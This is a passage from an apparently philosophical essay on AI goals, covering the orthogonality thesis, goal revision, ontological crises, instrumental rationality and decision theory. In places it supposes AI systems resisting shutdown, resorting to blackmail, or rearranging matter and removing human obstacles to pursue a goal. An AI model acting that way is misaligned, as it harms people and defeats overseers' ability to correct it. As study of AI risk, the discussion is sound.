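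Bostrom can allow that anybody who fully grasped a moral truth would feel moved by it, because a brilliant planner might lack the ability to grasp it that way, or might have some other desire that is stronger. An opponent could insist that such an AI wouldn't really understand morality, but that wouldn't make anyone safer if, as Arbital imagines, the AI could predict with great accuracy everything people say and think about right and wrong.

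Even if the Tall Order is true, it might not protect us. Häggström raises a possibility Bostrom has discussed, that morality requires creating as much pleasure as possible. An AI that acted on this might rearrange all the matter it could reach, including our bodies, into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Häggström doubts the Tall Order but doesn't rule it out, and he concludes that it lowers the risk from AI without removing it.

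### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a goal, but object to its use in the usual argument that AI threatens humanity's existence. That argument has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon think "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. In the first premise it means general intelligence, the human kind on a larger scale, which includes thinking about whether a goal is worth having. In the second it means only instrumental intelligence. If so, the argument is invalid.

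Müller and Cannon illustrate this with games. An adult playing chess with a small child may let the child win because she sees that the point is for both of them to enjoy it. A chess program can't step outside the game like this, which is also why it isn't dangerous. To become dangerous, it would have to realise, for instance, that it can't win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon ask why an AI that got this far would stop before asking whether winning matters. They also imagine a vastly improved Go program. People who warn of the risk expect it to think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, but not to think that keeping a promise is better than breaking one. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary.

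Häggström replies that the program could consider both thoughts, but considering a thought doesn't mean accepting it. A more intelligent AI is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because intelligence includes avoiding false conclusions. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then keeping a promise is no better than breaking it when the number of wins is the same. If "better" means something else, the program can agree that keeping promises is better and keep pursuing wins at Go.

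This seems right about the argument's validity. A planner that could outwit people in every practical matter, including persuasion and war, would be hard to control whether or not it ever evaluated its goal. Instrumental intelligence is therefore enough for both premises. Müller and Cannon accept that very capable instrumental AI could do great damage, though they wouldn't call it superintelligent.

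But they are right that people do reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones. The thesis allows for an agent that reflects and keeps its goal, but doesn't establish how common such agents would be. Häggström thinks a superintelligent AI would sometimes reflect on its final goal, and that how often might depend on its design. He suggests that people change their goals so readily because they don't know what they ultimately want.

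### Do values and intelligence grow together?

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, rejects the idea that knowledge and values are separate. In animals they evolved together. The bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a berry is both a dislike of the berry and a prediction that it is poisonous. An animal's values also direct its attention to dangers and opportunities, and it mostly ignores everything else. Heylighen thinks that no intelligent being could cope with the real world without such a filter.

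His argument rests on the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of the countless facts about a situation matter. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game has about 60 turns, which gives 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible games. That is more than the number of particles in the universe, and life has far more possibilities than chess. An AI that judged every sequence of steps only by how many paperclips it produced would never finish its calculations. If it set out to remove every obstacle to its plans, it would have to consider termites, sunspots and nesting birds as well as every human being.

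Heylighen thinks language models avoid the problem because human writing has taught them what people find relevant and acceptable, as well as what is true. If someone asked one to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, he is sure it would never propose human flesh as a raw material, because the idea is so alien to ordinary knowledge and values. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models.

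Heylighen is right that no agent can examine every possibility, but this doesn't tie intelligence to human values. Chess programs face the same 10⁸⁸ games, and they beat every human player by concentrating on promising moves. Strong programs also exist for a variant of chess in which a player wins by losing all his pieces. How a program evaluates moves has to fit its goal, since an evaluation that works in ordinary chess would fail in the variant. But programmers can use much the same methods for these two nearly opposite goals. A sand-counting AI would likewise need to judge what helped it count sand. It could learn from human books that termites eat houses without coming to care about the people who live in them.

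Language models are a harder case because they learn facts and values from the same text. Heylighen's argument gives some reason to expect fairly human values from a model trained on human writing. But that writing also describes how murderers and swindlers think, and Heylighen accepts that a model might resort to blackmail in trying to help its user unless developers train it not to. His argument is about which agents are likely, so it is compatible with Bostrom's thesis.

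### Changing a goal and interpreting it

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a brilliant paperclip maximiser couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal, and switch. Häggström answered that an AI which did this must have wanted something like "paperclips, until I find a worthier goal" all along, rather than simply paperclips. He later admitted that this answer is a little circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a fixed final goal. The answer would also let us describe any change of goal as part of the original goal. For example, we could say that the boy with the football cards had wanted "cards until I am fifteen, and then something else" from the start.

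An agent with one precise goal would normally reject a replacement, because adopting it would lead to less of what the agent now wants. Reasoning could more easily change what an agent pursues if its goal is vague, if it has several goals, or if its goal depends on an understanding of the world that may be incomplete or wrong.

Aristotle wrote that we deliberate about means, not ends. Aurel Kolnai disagreed in *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962), and Henry Richardson developed a similar view to Kolnai's in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). They held that many ends are too indefinite to act on until we have thought about what they involve. A man who wants a good holiday has to decide what would count as one. If he settles on walking in the hills, the walking is what the good holiday consists of, rather than a means to it. Richardson required that whatever satisfies the more specific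 end also satisfy the original.

Even a goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay needs some interpretation. Geologists usually call a grain sand if it is between a sixteenth of a millimetre and two millimetres across, and much of Boracay's sand is broken coral and shell. The AI might decide to count every loose fragment of that size above the low-tide line, whatever its material. That total would be a count of the grains of sand on Boracay, on one reasonable reading of the phrase. The AI would therefore only have interpreted its goal, whereas deciding to count the hotels would have changed it.

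How an AI interprets a vague goal can still change what it pursues. Two AIs might start with the same goal, and one might include the shell fragments in its total while the other left them out. Each would then regard the other's total as wrong, although either total would have satisfied both before they interpreted the goal. Similarly, a geometer who has adopted Euclid's parallel postulate can't consistently add the version that allows many parallels.

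### Seeking coherence among several goals

In *Superintelligence as Superethical* (2017), Steve Petersen considers AIs whose final goals are too complicated to program in advance. Such an AI would have to learn its goals, and Petersen argues that it would in effect reason about them by looking for a coherent way to fit them together.

Suppose a care robot has learned two terminal goals, to keep an old man from harm and to respect his decisions. He wants to walk to the shop on an icy morning. If the robot had a utility function with fixed weights for the two goals, it would just calculate which option scored higher. But it learned these goals from many examples, and they aren't that definite. It notices that it has always let him drink whisky and climb ladders. The simplest account of everything it has learned is that it should protect him from harms he hasn't chosen to risk, so it helps him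 get ready to go.

The new goal allows for him slipping and breaking his wrist, but the old one didn't. By Richardson's standard, the robot has changed its goal. Someone could reply that it has discovered what it wanted all along. This is plausible if the robot had never really tried to stop him taking risks, but much less so if it used to lock the door whenever there was ice.

Petersen also argues that there are no sharp lines between one agent's goals and another's, so an AI's reasoning about its own goals might extend to other people's goals and become ethical. This step is weaker, because an agent can care about its own goals and not another's even if no sharp line separates them, just as a painter can like red and dislike yellow although the two blend through orange. Making goals coherent also may not remove bad ones. Sharon Street's Caligula is perfectly consistent, and an AI that only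 wants to count sand has no second goal to reconcile with the first.

Häggström, crediting Armstrong, treats an AI's goal as a point that moves as the AI reflects, and asks where it could come to rest. According to the orthogonality thesis, most goals are possible resting places. If the Moral Realism Tall Order holds, there is only one. There could also be some number in between, in which case the AI's initial goal would help determine where it ended up, and designers would need to start it near a good resting place.

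### Choosing an end

Engineers call a robot autonomous if it can pursue a goal without human guidance. Philosophers usually mean that an agent decides for itself what its goal or principle of action will be. Wolfhart Totschnig, in *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), argues that an AI could be autonomous in the philosophers' sense. Most writers on the long-term risks of AI have thought that an AI couldn't rationally change its final goal, because the change would be bad for the goal it already has. Totschnig thinks they rely on doubtful assumptions about what goals are, and that a general AI may well modify its final goal as its understanding of the world develops.

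Suppose an AI learns Go before it learns anything else. The only outcomes it can represent are finished games, and it prefers to win more of them. Later it learns about people, hospitals and forests. Its old preferences don't cover a choice between two worlds in which it wins the same number of games but only one has any forests. It could treat the two worlds as equally good and keep the utility function

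U = games won

or it could come to care a little about forests, as in

U = games won + 0.1 × forests

Both functions fit every preference the AI had when it knew only about games. If it adopts the second, it gains a terminal goal and does more than interpret its old one, because it will now give up a game to save eleven forests. Totschnig's opponents would expect the AI to keep the first function, and they would be right if its programmers had written a rule that counts only games. If its preferences came from training, nothing guarantees that it will keep the first function.

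It is harder to see how *reasoning* could have brought the AI to care about forests. If it had a reason to start caring, that reason presumably appealed to something it already cared about, so its concern for forests derives from an older goal. If it had no reason, the new goal may be independent of its older ones, but the AI didn't arrive at it by reasoning. Kant would answer that reason can supply an end by itself, which Hume denied.

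### When a goal refers to something that doesn't exist

In AI research, an ontology is a model's inventory of the things that exist and the states they can be in. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) examines agents whose goal has no clear meaning after they replace their ontology. For example, an AI's goal might be for a tank to be full of caloric, the invisible fluid that late eighteenth-century chemists identified with heat. The AI then learns that caloric doesn't exist and that a hot tank is one whose molecules move fast. Its utility function assigns 1 to a full tank and 0 to an empty one, but assigns no number to fast or slow molecules, so the AI can't plan until it has translated its goal into the new ontology.

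One approach that de Blanc considered is to match the states of the new model with those of the old one according to how they behave. In the old model, ice always melts in a full tank and never in an empty one. In the new model it always melts if the molecules are fast, never if they are slow, and six times out of ten if they have a medium speed. Fast molecules therefore correspond to a full tank and get a utility of 1, and slow ones correspond to an empty tank and get 0. Medium ones behave like a tank with a 0.6 chance of being full:

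U(medium) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

This is mostly interpretation. The AI goes on heating the tank, and it would be odd to say that chemists who gave up caloric stopped wanting warm houses. But the result depends on which behaviour the AI compares. If it used boiling water instead of melting ice, it might get a different number for the medium speed, and the original goal doesn't determine which comparison is right.

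The physicist Max Tegmark has described a case in which translation fails. An AI wants to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven, so it encourages compassion and churchgoing. Then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of human beings and concludes that there are no souls. Since no outcome can now include any saved souls, all its actions have the same expected utility. The AI might go on encouraging compassion, but this would then be a new terminal goal rather than a means to the old one.

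*Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström, 2019) examined four possible weaknesses in the theory of AI goals that Bostrom helped to develop: Tegmark's challenge, moral realism, goals that refer to themselves and the untidiness of human motives. Häggström found these criticisms "far from conclusive", but thought they called for some caution about predictions based on the theory. Tegmark's challenge is stronger for goals that depend on things that may not exist. An AI that wants to save souls could lose its goal if learning more about the brain convinced it that there are no souls, whereas an AI that wants to count sand is unlikely to lose its goal this way.

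## Does having an end commit an agent to the means?

Boracay is an island, so an AI that wants to count its sand will presumably want a boat. People draw conclusions like this about each other all the time. Written out in full, the inference has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The AI intends to count the sand on Boracay.
2. It believes that it will count the sand only if it intends to hire a boat.
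3. So it intends to hire a boat.

The general pattern is that an agent intends an end E, believes it will achieve E only if it intends a means M, and so intends M. This looks like a short proof, with the terminal goal as an axiom and the intention to take the means as a theorem. Philosophers also treat the pattern as a standard for agents. Their instrumental principle requires an agent to intend the means it believes necessary to its end, or else to give up the end or the belief.

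The second premise is worded awkwardly because an agent doesn't have to intend what will happen anyway, even if her end requires it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dentist who intends to pull out a tooth and believes she can't do it without causing pain. She has to intend to use her instruments, but not to cause the pain. In *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, Broome (2005) gives the example of the Queen, who intends to catch a plane at ten and believes she will catch it only if she is awake at six. She is getting up at five to feed the corgis, so she can be perfectly rational without intending to be awake at six.

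An agent can also leave the means for later. Broome was responding to Joseph Raz's *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* (2005), and Raz replied with several cases of this kind. A man may intend to retire to the seaside in twenty years and have no plans for getting there. A smoker may believe that stopping completely is the only way to give up, but still be working up the nerve. Neither is irrational yet. Broome's version of the principle can probably allow for both men, because it covers only means that the agent believes it must intend now. But this restriction means the principle applies much less often than one might expect. For example, an AI may intend to count the sand next year without yet having made any enquiries about boats.

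### The man on the windowsill

Even with these conditions, the premises can be true and the conclusion false. In another of Broome's examples, a man knows that his hotel is on fire and that he can escape only if he intends to go through the open window. He intends to live, but he sits on the windowsill, singing happily, until the fire kills him. He has no false beliefs and has forgotten nothing. In more realistic cases, grief, rage or depression can have the same effect.

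Some philosophers have tried to turn the inference into ordinary logic by assuming that anyone who intends to do something believes she will do it. The man then believes that he will live, and that he will live only if he intends to go through the window. From these beliefs he can infer that he intends to go through the window. But this conclusion is only a belief about himself, and he could hold it falsely while he sings. The assumption is also doubtful. A cyclist may intend to stop at a bookshop on her way home without believing that she will, because she knows she tends to ride on autopilot.

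Kant wrote in the *Groundwork* that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means in his power, so far as reason has decisive influence on him. He called this analytic, meaning that it follows from the concept of willing an end, as being unmarried follows from the concept of a bachelor. Willing in this sense is closer to intending than to wanting. Someone can coherently want a BMW for years without intending to take the sort of job that would pay for one.

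Kant also stated the claim without the qualification about reason, and in that form it seems too strong. The man on the windowsill would be impossible, because he couldn't have willed to live without also willing to leave. There would also be no point in telling people to take the means to their ends. Kant expressed the principle as an imperative, and he thought imperatives only make sense for a will that can disobey them.

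A few philosophers defend the strong claim, and they can insist that the singing man no longer really intends to live. The inference then holds, but it doesn't help us predict what an AI will do, because we couldn't say that the AI intended to count sand until we knew it would take the necessary means, which is what we wanted to predict.

### Carroll's tortoise

In 1895, Lewis Carroll published a short dialogue about a similar gap in logic. A tortoise accepts two statements from Euclid: that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. But it doesn't accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles gets it to accept a third statement, that if the first two are true then the sides must be equal, and it still doesn't accept the conclusion. Achilles can keep adding such statements forever without getting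 any further, because the tortoise never applies them.

The tortoise needs a rule of inference, a way of moving from some statements to others. Here the rule is modus ponens, which takes us from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q". Writing the rule down as one more axiom doesn't help someone who never uses it.

The same thing can happen with action. Suppose an agent has an end and knows the necessary means, but doesn't intend the means because it never applies the instrumental principle to any of its ends. Giving it the further end of being instrumentally rational wouldn't help, because it wouldn't take the means to that end either.

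The system in Yudkowsky's penicillin example avoids this problem because, after scoring giving the drug at 0.9 and withholding it at 0.3, it picks the action with the higher score. If a programmer deleted the instruction to pick, the program would produce the two numbers and stop. The programmer might try to fix this by adding 10 to the utility of every outcome in which the program takes the highest-scoring action. The score for giving penicillin would rise to 10.9, but the program would still stop without picking an action.

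Yudkowsky applied Carroll's story to minds in *Created Already In Motion* (2008). He imagines a mind that believes it is "fuzzle" (a nonsense word for something like "right") to pull a toddler off the train tracks. The mind won't save the toddler unless it also has a process that sends whatever it believes to be fuzzle to the part that controls its actions. Yudkowsky calls this process a "dynamic", meaning something that happens in a mind rather than information stored there. One reader objected that the tortoise could demand a second dynamic telling the mind to run the first, and then a third. The reply was that dynamics "don't say things; they do things". A rock has no dynamics, so no argument could persuade it to save the toddler.

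An AI's decision procedure is a dynamic in this sense. If the AI's terminal goal is like an axiom, its decision procedure is like a rule of inference, and we can't derive any action from the goal without that rule.

Philosophers have also used the regress to argue that instrumental rationality has a special status. Railton (1997), in *On the Hypothetical and Non-Hypothetical in Reasoning about Belief and Action*, considers a sceptic who asks why he should comply with the norms of practical rationality. Railton argues that the sceptic already accepts instrumental rationality, because he is asking whether complying would serve his ends. Railton then uses the regress to argue that instrumental rationality can't be just another end, which the sceptic could give up if he liked. But the sceptic could agree that it isn't an end, think of it as a capacity like long division, and still ask why he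 should exercise it.

James Dreier drew a more ambitious conclusion, that the only ultimate reasons are instrumental ones. He argued that we can't give reasons for action to somebody who never connects ends with means, just as we can't give the tortoise a reason to believe anything by supplying premises, because it won't draw conclusions from them. His conclusion doesn't follow. Someone may have to read to learn from a train timetable, but the timetable is still about trains. In the same way, an agent may need instrumental rationality to respond to reasons, even if some of those reasons have nothing to do with its existing desires.

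Brunero (2005) rejects both Railton's and Dreier's use of the paradox. In his view, instrumental rationality involves a higher-order commitment to combine willing an end with taking the necessary means. This commitment governs how an agent handles its ends, so it isn't itself one of them.

### What is wrong with the singing man?

Hume held that only beliefs can be contrary to reason. If so, there is nothing unreasonable about the singing man, because he has no false beliefs. Jean Hampton, Elijah Millgram and Christine Korsgaard have therefore read Hume as a sceptic about reasoning to means as well as about ends, though other philosophers dispute this reading.

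The sceptical view is hard to accept. The singing man seems plainly irrational, but we would miss this if we looked only for false beliefs. We would also find fault with a driver who wants to get to Memphis and stays on the wrong motorway because he thinks it goes there, even though his intention fits his goal and his beliefs.

Parfit (2001) gives an example that is nearly the reverse of Broome's. If Parfit falsely believes his hotel is on fire, it may be rational for him to jump into the canal, but he has no reason to. Reasons in his sense depend on the facts, while rationality depends on what the agent believes. In *Structural Rationality*, Kiesewetter and Worsnip use "structural" for the kind of rationality that consists in having attitudes that fit together. We can judge it while knowing very little about a person. Someone who intends to go to medical school, believes she must take the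 entrance exam to get in, and doesn't intend to take it is structurally irrational, even if she would make a terrible doctor.

Korsgaard thinks that willing an end means committing oneself to realising it, which includes a commitment to the means. People can break their commitments, so her account allows the singing man to exist and explains what is wrong with him, which is that he fails by a standard he has set for himself. But she also holds that willing an end involves seeing something good in it, and this isn't always true. A man who sees nothing good in having another cigarette may still search the house methodically for matches. Wallace (2001) argues that agents can commit themselves to ends that they don't really endorse.

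Korsgaard's second argument is that if timidity, idleness or depression always diverts a person from her ends, she never really wills anything, because one impulse just follows another and there is no agent separate from them. This argument applies only to someone who fails nearly all the time. A person who takes the means to her ends every day of the year except one is still an agent, so the argument doesn't show why she had to take them on that day as well.

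This is less of a problem if we only want to know what goals an AI has. We would have little basis for saying that an AI had the goal of counting sand if it never did anything to pursue it. But it could have the goal and still fail to take some of the necessary means, as people do.

### The ruler and his rival

Suppose a ruler intends to stay in power and believes he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. Philosophers disagree about whether the instrumental principle then requires him to intend the killing. It depends on how much of the sentence the word "requires" covers:

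- In the narrow-scope form, if he intends to stay in power and believes that this depends on his intending to kill his rival, then rationality requires him to intend to kill his rival.
- In the wide-scope form, rationality requires him to do one of three things: give up the intention to stay in power, give up the belief, or intend to kill his rival.

On the narrow-scope form, if people ought to do whatever rationality requires, the ruler ought to intend to kill his rival simply because he wants to keep his job. This is the same kind of bootstrapping as creating a reason by adopting a pointless end. Kant would have had a further difficulty, because reason would both require the killing as a means and forbid it as a wrong.

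The wide-scope form avoids this result, because the ruler can satisfy it by retiring. We can't infer from what he intends and believes that he ought to intend the killing. Broome compares that inference to a familiar fallacy about necessity. Necessarily, if Tom is a bachelor, he is unmarried. But if Tom is a bachelor, it doesn't follow that he is necessarily unmarried, since he could have got married last year.

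But the three ways of satisfying the requirement don't seem equally good. If the ruler persuades himself, without new evidence, that his rival is harmless, he has satisfied the wide-scope form just as well as if he had retired. Defenders of this form can answer that he has broken a different requirement, to base his beliefs on the evidence. This seems reasonable, but it means that the instrumental principle alone doesn't determine which of the three ways a rational agent would take.

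The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* gives a harder case, in which a ruler can't change either his intention or his belief. He can then satisfy the requirement only by intending the killing. If he ought to satisfy it, and ought to do whatever is necessary for something he ought to do, then he ought to intend the killing after all. An AI whose designers had made its goal unchangeable would be in the same position whenever it had good evidence that some terrible means was necessary.

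Michael Bratman has suggested a solution. He thinks we have a reason to be coherent only because we have a reason to govern ourselves. Someone who can't revise an end isn't governing himself in that area, so he has no reason to be coherent there. But the ruler might not know that his ambition is fixed. If he thinks carefully and decides on the killing, he does seem to be governing himself, and so to have a reason to be coherent.

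### Is there a reason to be coherent?

Raz denies that there is any special rationality of means and ends. A teacher who believes he ought to care about teaching well, but doesn't care, shows weakness in adopting an end. If he does care, but writes no detailed comments on his students' essays even though he believes good teaching requires them, he shows weakness about a means. Raz thinks the same failing explains both cases.

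He also thinks that having an end doesn't give anyone a reason to take the means. The teacher has a reason to write the comments because good teaching is worthwhile, and he would have that reason even if he didn't care about teaching well. We have good reason to be rational agents in general, because it helps us achieve a great deal, but it doesn't follow that we have a reason to be coherent on each occasion. A man who intends to kill his boss, for example, gains nothing worthwhile by pursuing that end efficiently. Good eyesight is similar, since it is worth having even though a person is sometimes better off not seeing something.

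In *Why Be Rational?* (2005), Niko Kolodny tries to explain why we feel pressure to be coherent. When we tell someone it is irrational not to take the means to her end, we are pointing out what she already thinks she has reason to do. The pressure comes from her own beliefs about her reasons, which may be wrong, so on this view rationality only appears to give us reasons.

One case is awkward for Kolodny. A woman intends to kill her boss and believes that she will succeed only if she intends to poison the office coffee. She knows she ought to give up the idea, but instead she forms the intention to poison the coffee. This goes against her reasons and her own judgement about them, but she is no longer incoherent in the way she was before, and she seems to have met some requirement. Kolodny's account doesn't explain which one. Raz could reply that her planning now works as it should, but that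 this gives her no reason to poison anybody.

Others have looked for a reason to be coherent that applies on every occasion. Jonathan Way points to wasted effort. Someone who intends an end keeps checking her progress and watching for opportunities, which is wasted effort if she won't take a necessary step. The waste is real, but it might be small compared with the harm of achieving a bad end. Broome once wrote as if we always had reason to be coherent, but he later said that he had been careless and knew of no convincing argument either way.

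We can predict whether the woman will poison the coffee without settling this, but we need to know how reliably she carries out her intentions and whether her doubts will stop her.

### When several means would do

In all the examples so far, the agent believes the means is necessary. But most goals can be achieved in more than one way. The AI could reach Boracay by ferry or helicopter, so its goal doesn't commit it to the ferry.

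Anthony Kenny proposed a logic for reasoning from ends to means in *Practical Inference* (1966). In one of his examples, a man has to be in London at 4.15. If he catches the 2.30 train, he will be there at 4.15, so he decides to catch it. In ordinary logic this is a mistake, like arguing that if it rained the street would be wet, and the street is wet, so it rained. Kenny thought that practical reasoning has a different purpose. Ordinary rules of inference keep us from moving from truths to falsehoods, while the rules of practical reasoning should keep us from moving from a plan that would satisfy our desires to one that wouldn't. He called this the logic of satisfactoriness.

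In Kenny's logic, we can infer a plan from a goal if carrying out the plan would guarantee the goal. This reverses ordinary logic, in which we infer whatever the premises guarantee. For example, "I will post the letter" entails "I will post the letter or burn it". But someone who wants to post a letter can't infer the plan of posting it or burning it, because he could carry out that plan by burning it.

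Satisfactory plans often conflict with each other, unlike theorems derived from consistent axioms. If driving would also get the man to London by 4.15, then driving and catching the 2.30 both follow from his goal, but he can't do both. Absurdly wasteful plans follow as well, such as buying the railway company and then catching the 2.30. So even if a drastic action would achieve an AI's goal, it is only one satisfactory plan among many. To predict that the AI would choose it, we need to know why the AI would prefer it to the others.

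Philosophers face similar difficulties when they ask how reasons pass from ends to means, which they call transmission. Suppose someone ought to take a job in Alaska and could get there by plane or by free passage on a merchant ship. If the flight costs more than the job pays, she ought not to fly, even though flying would get her there. Even a necessary means can be unacceptable. If a college could improve its policy only by killing the old don who vetoes every change, it should keep the policy it has.

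An agent can also go wrong when it reasons from an end to a means through several steps. Suppose a baker needs both a loaf and a cake for a display about Marie Antoinette. He has a reason to bake a loaf, and baking a giant loaf is one way to do that, but it would leave no flour for the cake. A planner that worked on one subgoal at a time without taking its purpose into account could make this mistake, like Yudkowsky's planner that tears off the car door with a steam shovel.

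If a reason for an end always carried over to both its necessary and its sufficient means, we could find a reason for anything. Suppose I have a reason to post a letter. I can't post it without doing at least one of two things: posting it or setting fire to the post office. So I have a reason to do at least one of them. Setting fire to the post office is sufficient for that, so I have a reason to set fire to the post office. This conclusion is clearly wrong, and the obvious step to reject is the last one, because setting fire to the post office satisfies the "either-or" without getting the letter posted.

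A means can also help to bring about an end without being worth taking. Suppose a doctor is about to give a patient a drug that is sure to relieve his pain. A second drug, if added, would neutralise the first and then combine with it to form a third, which would also relieve the pain. The second drug would then help cause the relief, but the doctor seems to have no reason to give it, however cheap it is, because the first drug would relieve the pain on its own.

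Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's Professor Procrastinate shows that an agent may do better not to take even a necessary means. He ought to review a certain book, and he can't review it unless he accepts the journal's invitation. But if he accepts, he will probably never write the review. His colleague Professor Dispatch, who has received the same invitation, almost certainly would. Suppose that a finished review is worth 10, a promised review that never arrives is worth −5 because the journal has waited for nothing, and declining is worth 0. If Procrastinate has a 0.1 chance of finishing and Dispatch a 0.9 chance, their expected utilities are:

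EU(Procrastinate accepts) = 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−5) = −3.5

EU(Dispatch accepts) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−5) = 8.5

On these figures, Dispatch should accept and Procrastinate should decline. Benjamin Kiesewetter has objected that if Procrastinate ought to write the review and also ought to decline, he can't do everything he ought to do. Kiesewetter would rather conclude that Procrastinate ought to accept and then write it. That is good advice for Procrastinate, who could write the review if he chose to. But an agent in his position would decline, while still wanting the review written, if it predicted its own future behaviour as it would any other fact and picked the action with the highest expected utility.

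## What besides the goal decides which action an agent takes?

Professor Procrastinate and Professor Dispatch want the same thing, but they should answer the invitation differently because they would behave differently after accepting it. No action follows from a goal without a world model, which is the agent's beliefs about what each action would lead to. The agent's choice also depends on which actions are open to it, which rule it uses to choose between them, how far ahead it looks, and how much computing it can do before it has to act.

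### One parcel, several routes

Suppose an AI drives a delivery van, and its only goal is to get a parcel to a customer by noon. Its utility function gives 1 if the parcel arrives on time and 0 otherwise, so the expected utility of an action is the probability that the parcel arrives on time. On the main road this probability is 0.80. On a side street it is 0.90 if the street is open, but the AI has heard about roadworks and thinks the chance that the street is open is 0.70. If the street is closed, the parcel will be late.

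EU(main road) = 0.80

EU(side street) = 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63

The AI takes the main road. If another driver had radioed to say that the roadworks seemed to be over, the AI might have raised its estimate from 0.70 to 0.95. The side street would then have scored 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, and the AI would have taken it. The two routes score equally when the estimate is about 0.89. Somebody who saw two of these vans take different routes might think they had different goals, even if the only difference was that one had received the radio message.

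If the AI also has a phone, it can ring the customer, who works near the depot, and there is a 0.95 chance that she will then collect the parcel before noon. Phoning beats both routes, so the van stays where it is. The AI's goal is the same, but a new option has led it to stop driving, which its long record of careful driving would not have suggested. We therefore can't assume that an AI will keep behaving as it always has once it has more options.

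### Actions that pay off later

Suppose instead that the AI has no phone and is back to thinking there is a 0.70 chance that the street is open, but can check a reliable traffic report before it leaves. Checking the report doesn't move the parcel an inch. To see what it is worth, the AI has to work backwards from what it would do afterwards. If the street is open, it will take the side street and succeed with probability 0.90. If not, it will take the main road and succeed with probability 0.80. The value of checking first is

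0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.87

This is better than setting off down either road immediately. Aristotle's doctor also reasoned backwards, from health to something he could do now, but he was looking for a single chain of steps, whereas the AI needs a plan for each report it might read.

The American mathematician Richard Bellman turned this kind of reasoning into a general method in the 1950s. In its simplest form, the equation named after him is

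V(s) = max_a Σ P(s′|s,a) · V(s′)

Here *s* is the state the agent is in, *a* is an action, and *s′* is a state that the action might lead to. V(s) is the value of a state, and "max" selects the action with the highest total. The goal sets the values of the final states, with 1 for a parcel delivered by noon and 0 for a late one. Every earlier state gets its value from the states the agent can reach from it.

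The equation shows how much an instrumental value depends on things other than the goal. Knowing that the side street is open is worth 0.90 to the AI, because the AI can then drive down it. If the van were too wide for the street, the same knowledge would be worth only 0.80, and the AI would have no reason to check the report.

How far ahead the agent looks can matter just as much. Suppose the AI has a parcel to deliver every day and wants as many as possible to arrive on time. If it takes the main road, the parcel arrives on time with probability 0.80. The AI could instead spend today exploring the back streets, which would make today's parcel late but raise the probability to 0.90 from tomorrow. Over seven days it can expect 7 × 0.80 = 5.6 on-time deliveries if it doesn't explore and 6 × 0.90 = 5.4 if it does. Over thirty days the figures are 24 and 26.1. An AI that always plans only a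 week ahead will therefore never explore, while one that plans a month ahead will explore today.

Programmers often use a discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1, instead of a cut-off. They multiply each day's result by γ once for every day that passes before it, then add up the results for all future days. If γ is 0.95, exploring scores 17.1 and staying on the main road scores 16, so the AI explores. If γ is 0.5, exploring scores 0.9 and staying scores 1.6, so the AI stays on the main road.

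It isn't always clear whether the discount factor, γ, is part of the goal. If an AI cared less about next month's customers than about today's, γ would be part of what it wants. If the firm had a 5 per cent chance of closing each day, a γ of 0.95 would represent a belief about whether the firm will survive. Programmers also choose γ just to make an AI easier to train. It then represents neither a belief nor anything they meant the AI to want, but it still affects the AI's behaviour.

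### When there isn't time to work it out

Checking the traffic report was worth it because it took no time. If it took ten minutes, and this lowered the chance of success on either road by 0.10, the chance of success after checking would be only 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.77. The AI should then take the main road without checking. Its own calculations also take time, so an AI with the same goal and beliefs could act differently on a faster computer.

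A computer can't plan a long delivery round in a reasonable time by trying every order of stops. Twenty stops can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, which would take 77 years to check at a billion a second. In 1962 Bellman, and independently Michael Held and Richard Karp, published a much faster method. The best way to finish a round depends on where the van is and which stops remain, but not on the order of the earlier stops, so a computer can solve each combination of position and remaining stops once and store the answer. For twenty stops this takes about 400 million steps, or less than a second, but for sixty it would still take about 130,000 years.

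Drivers manage by storing rougher answers as subgoals, such as filling the tank in the evening, keeping the phone charged and doing the north side of town first. A driver who had to work out every morning why pleasing customers required petrol would leave late or not at all. But an agent can keep following a stored subgoal after it stops being useful. Filling the tank the day before the firm scraps the van wastes money, and an AI that relied on the stored subgoal would fill it anyway. An observer could easily conclude that the AI wanted full tanks for their own sake.

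*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues against picturing advanced AI as an exact maximiser of expected utility, because exact maximisation is intractable in general. The computation it requires grows too fast as problems get bigger. An agent may therefore achieve more of what it wants by taking shortcuts, and to predict its actions we would need to know those shortcuts as well as its goal.

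### One goal and two ways of choosing

Two agents with the same goal, beliefs and options can still act differently if they use different rules for choosing. The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known example, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent who cares only about money can see $1,000 in a transparent box. Next to it is an opaque box that contains either $1 million or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already guessed which she will do, and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected her to take that box alone. In Donovan's *Causal vs. evidential decision theory* (2016), the predictor is 99 per cent accurate.

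Evidential decision theory uses the probability of each outcome *given* that the agent acts in a certain way. Her taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so

EU(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

EU(two boxes) = 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

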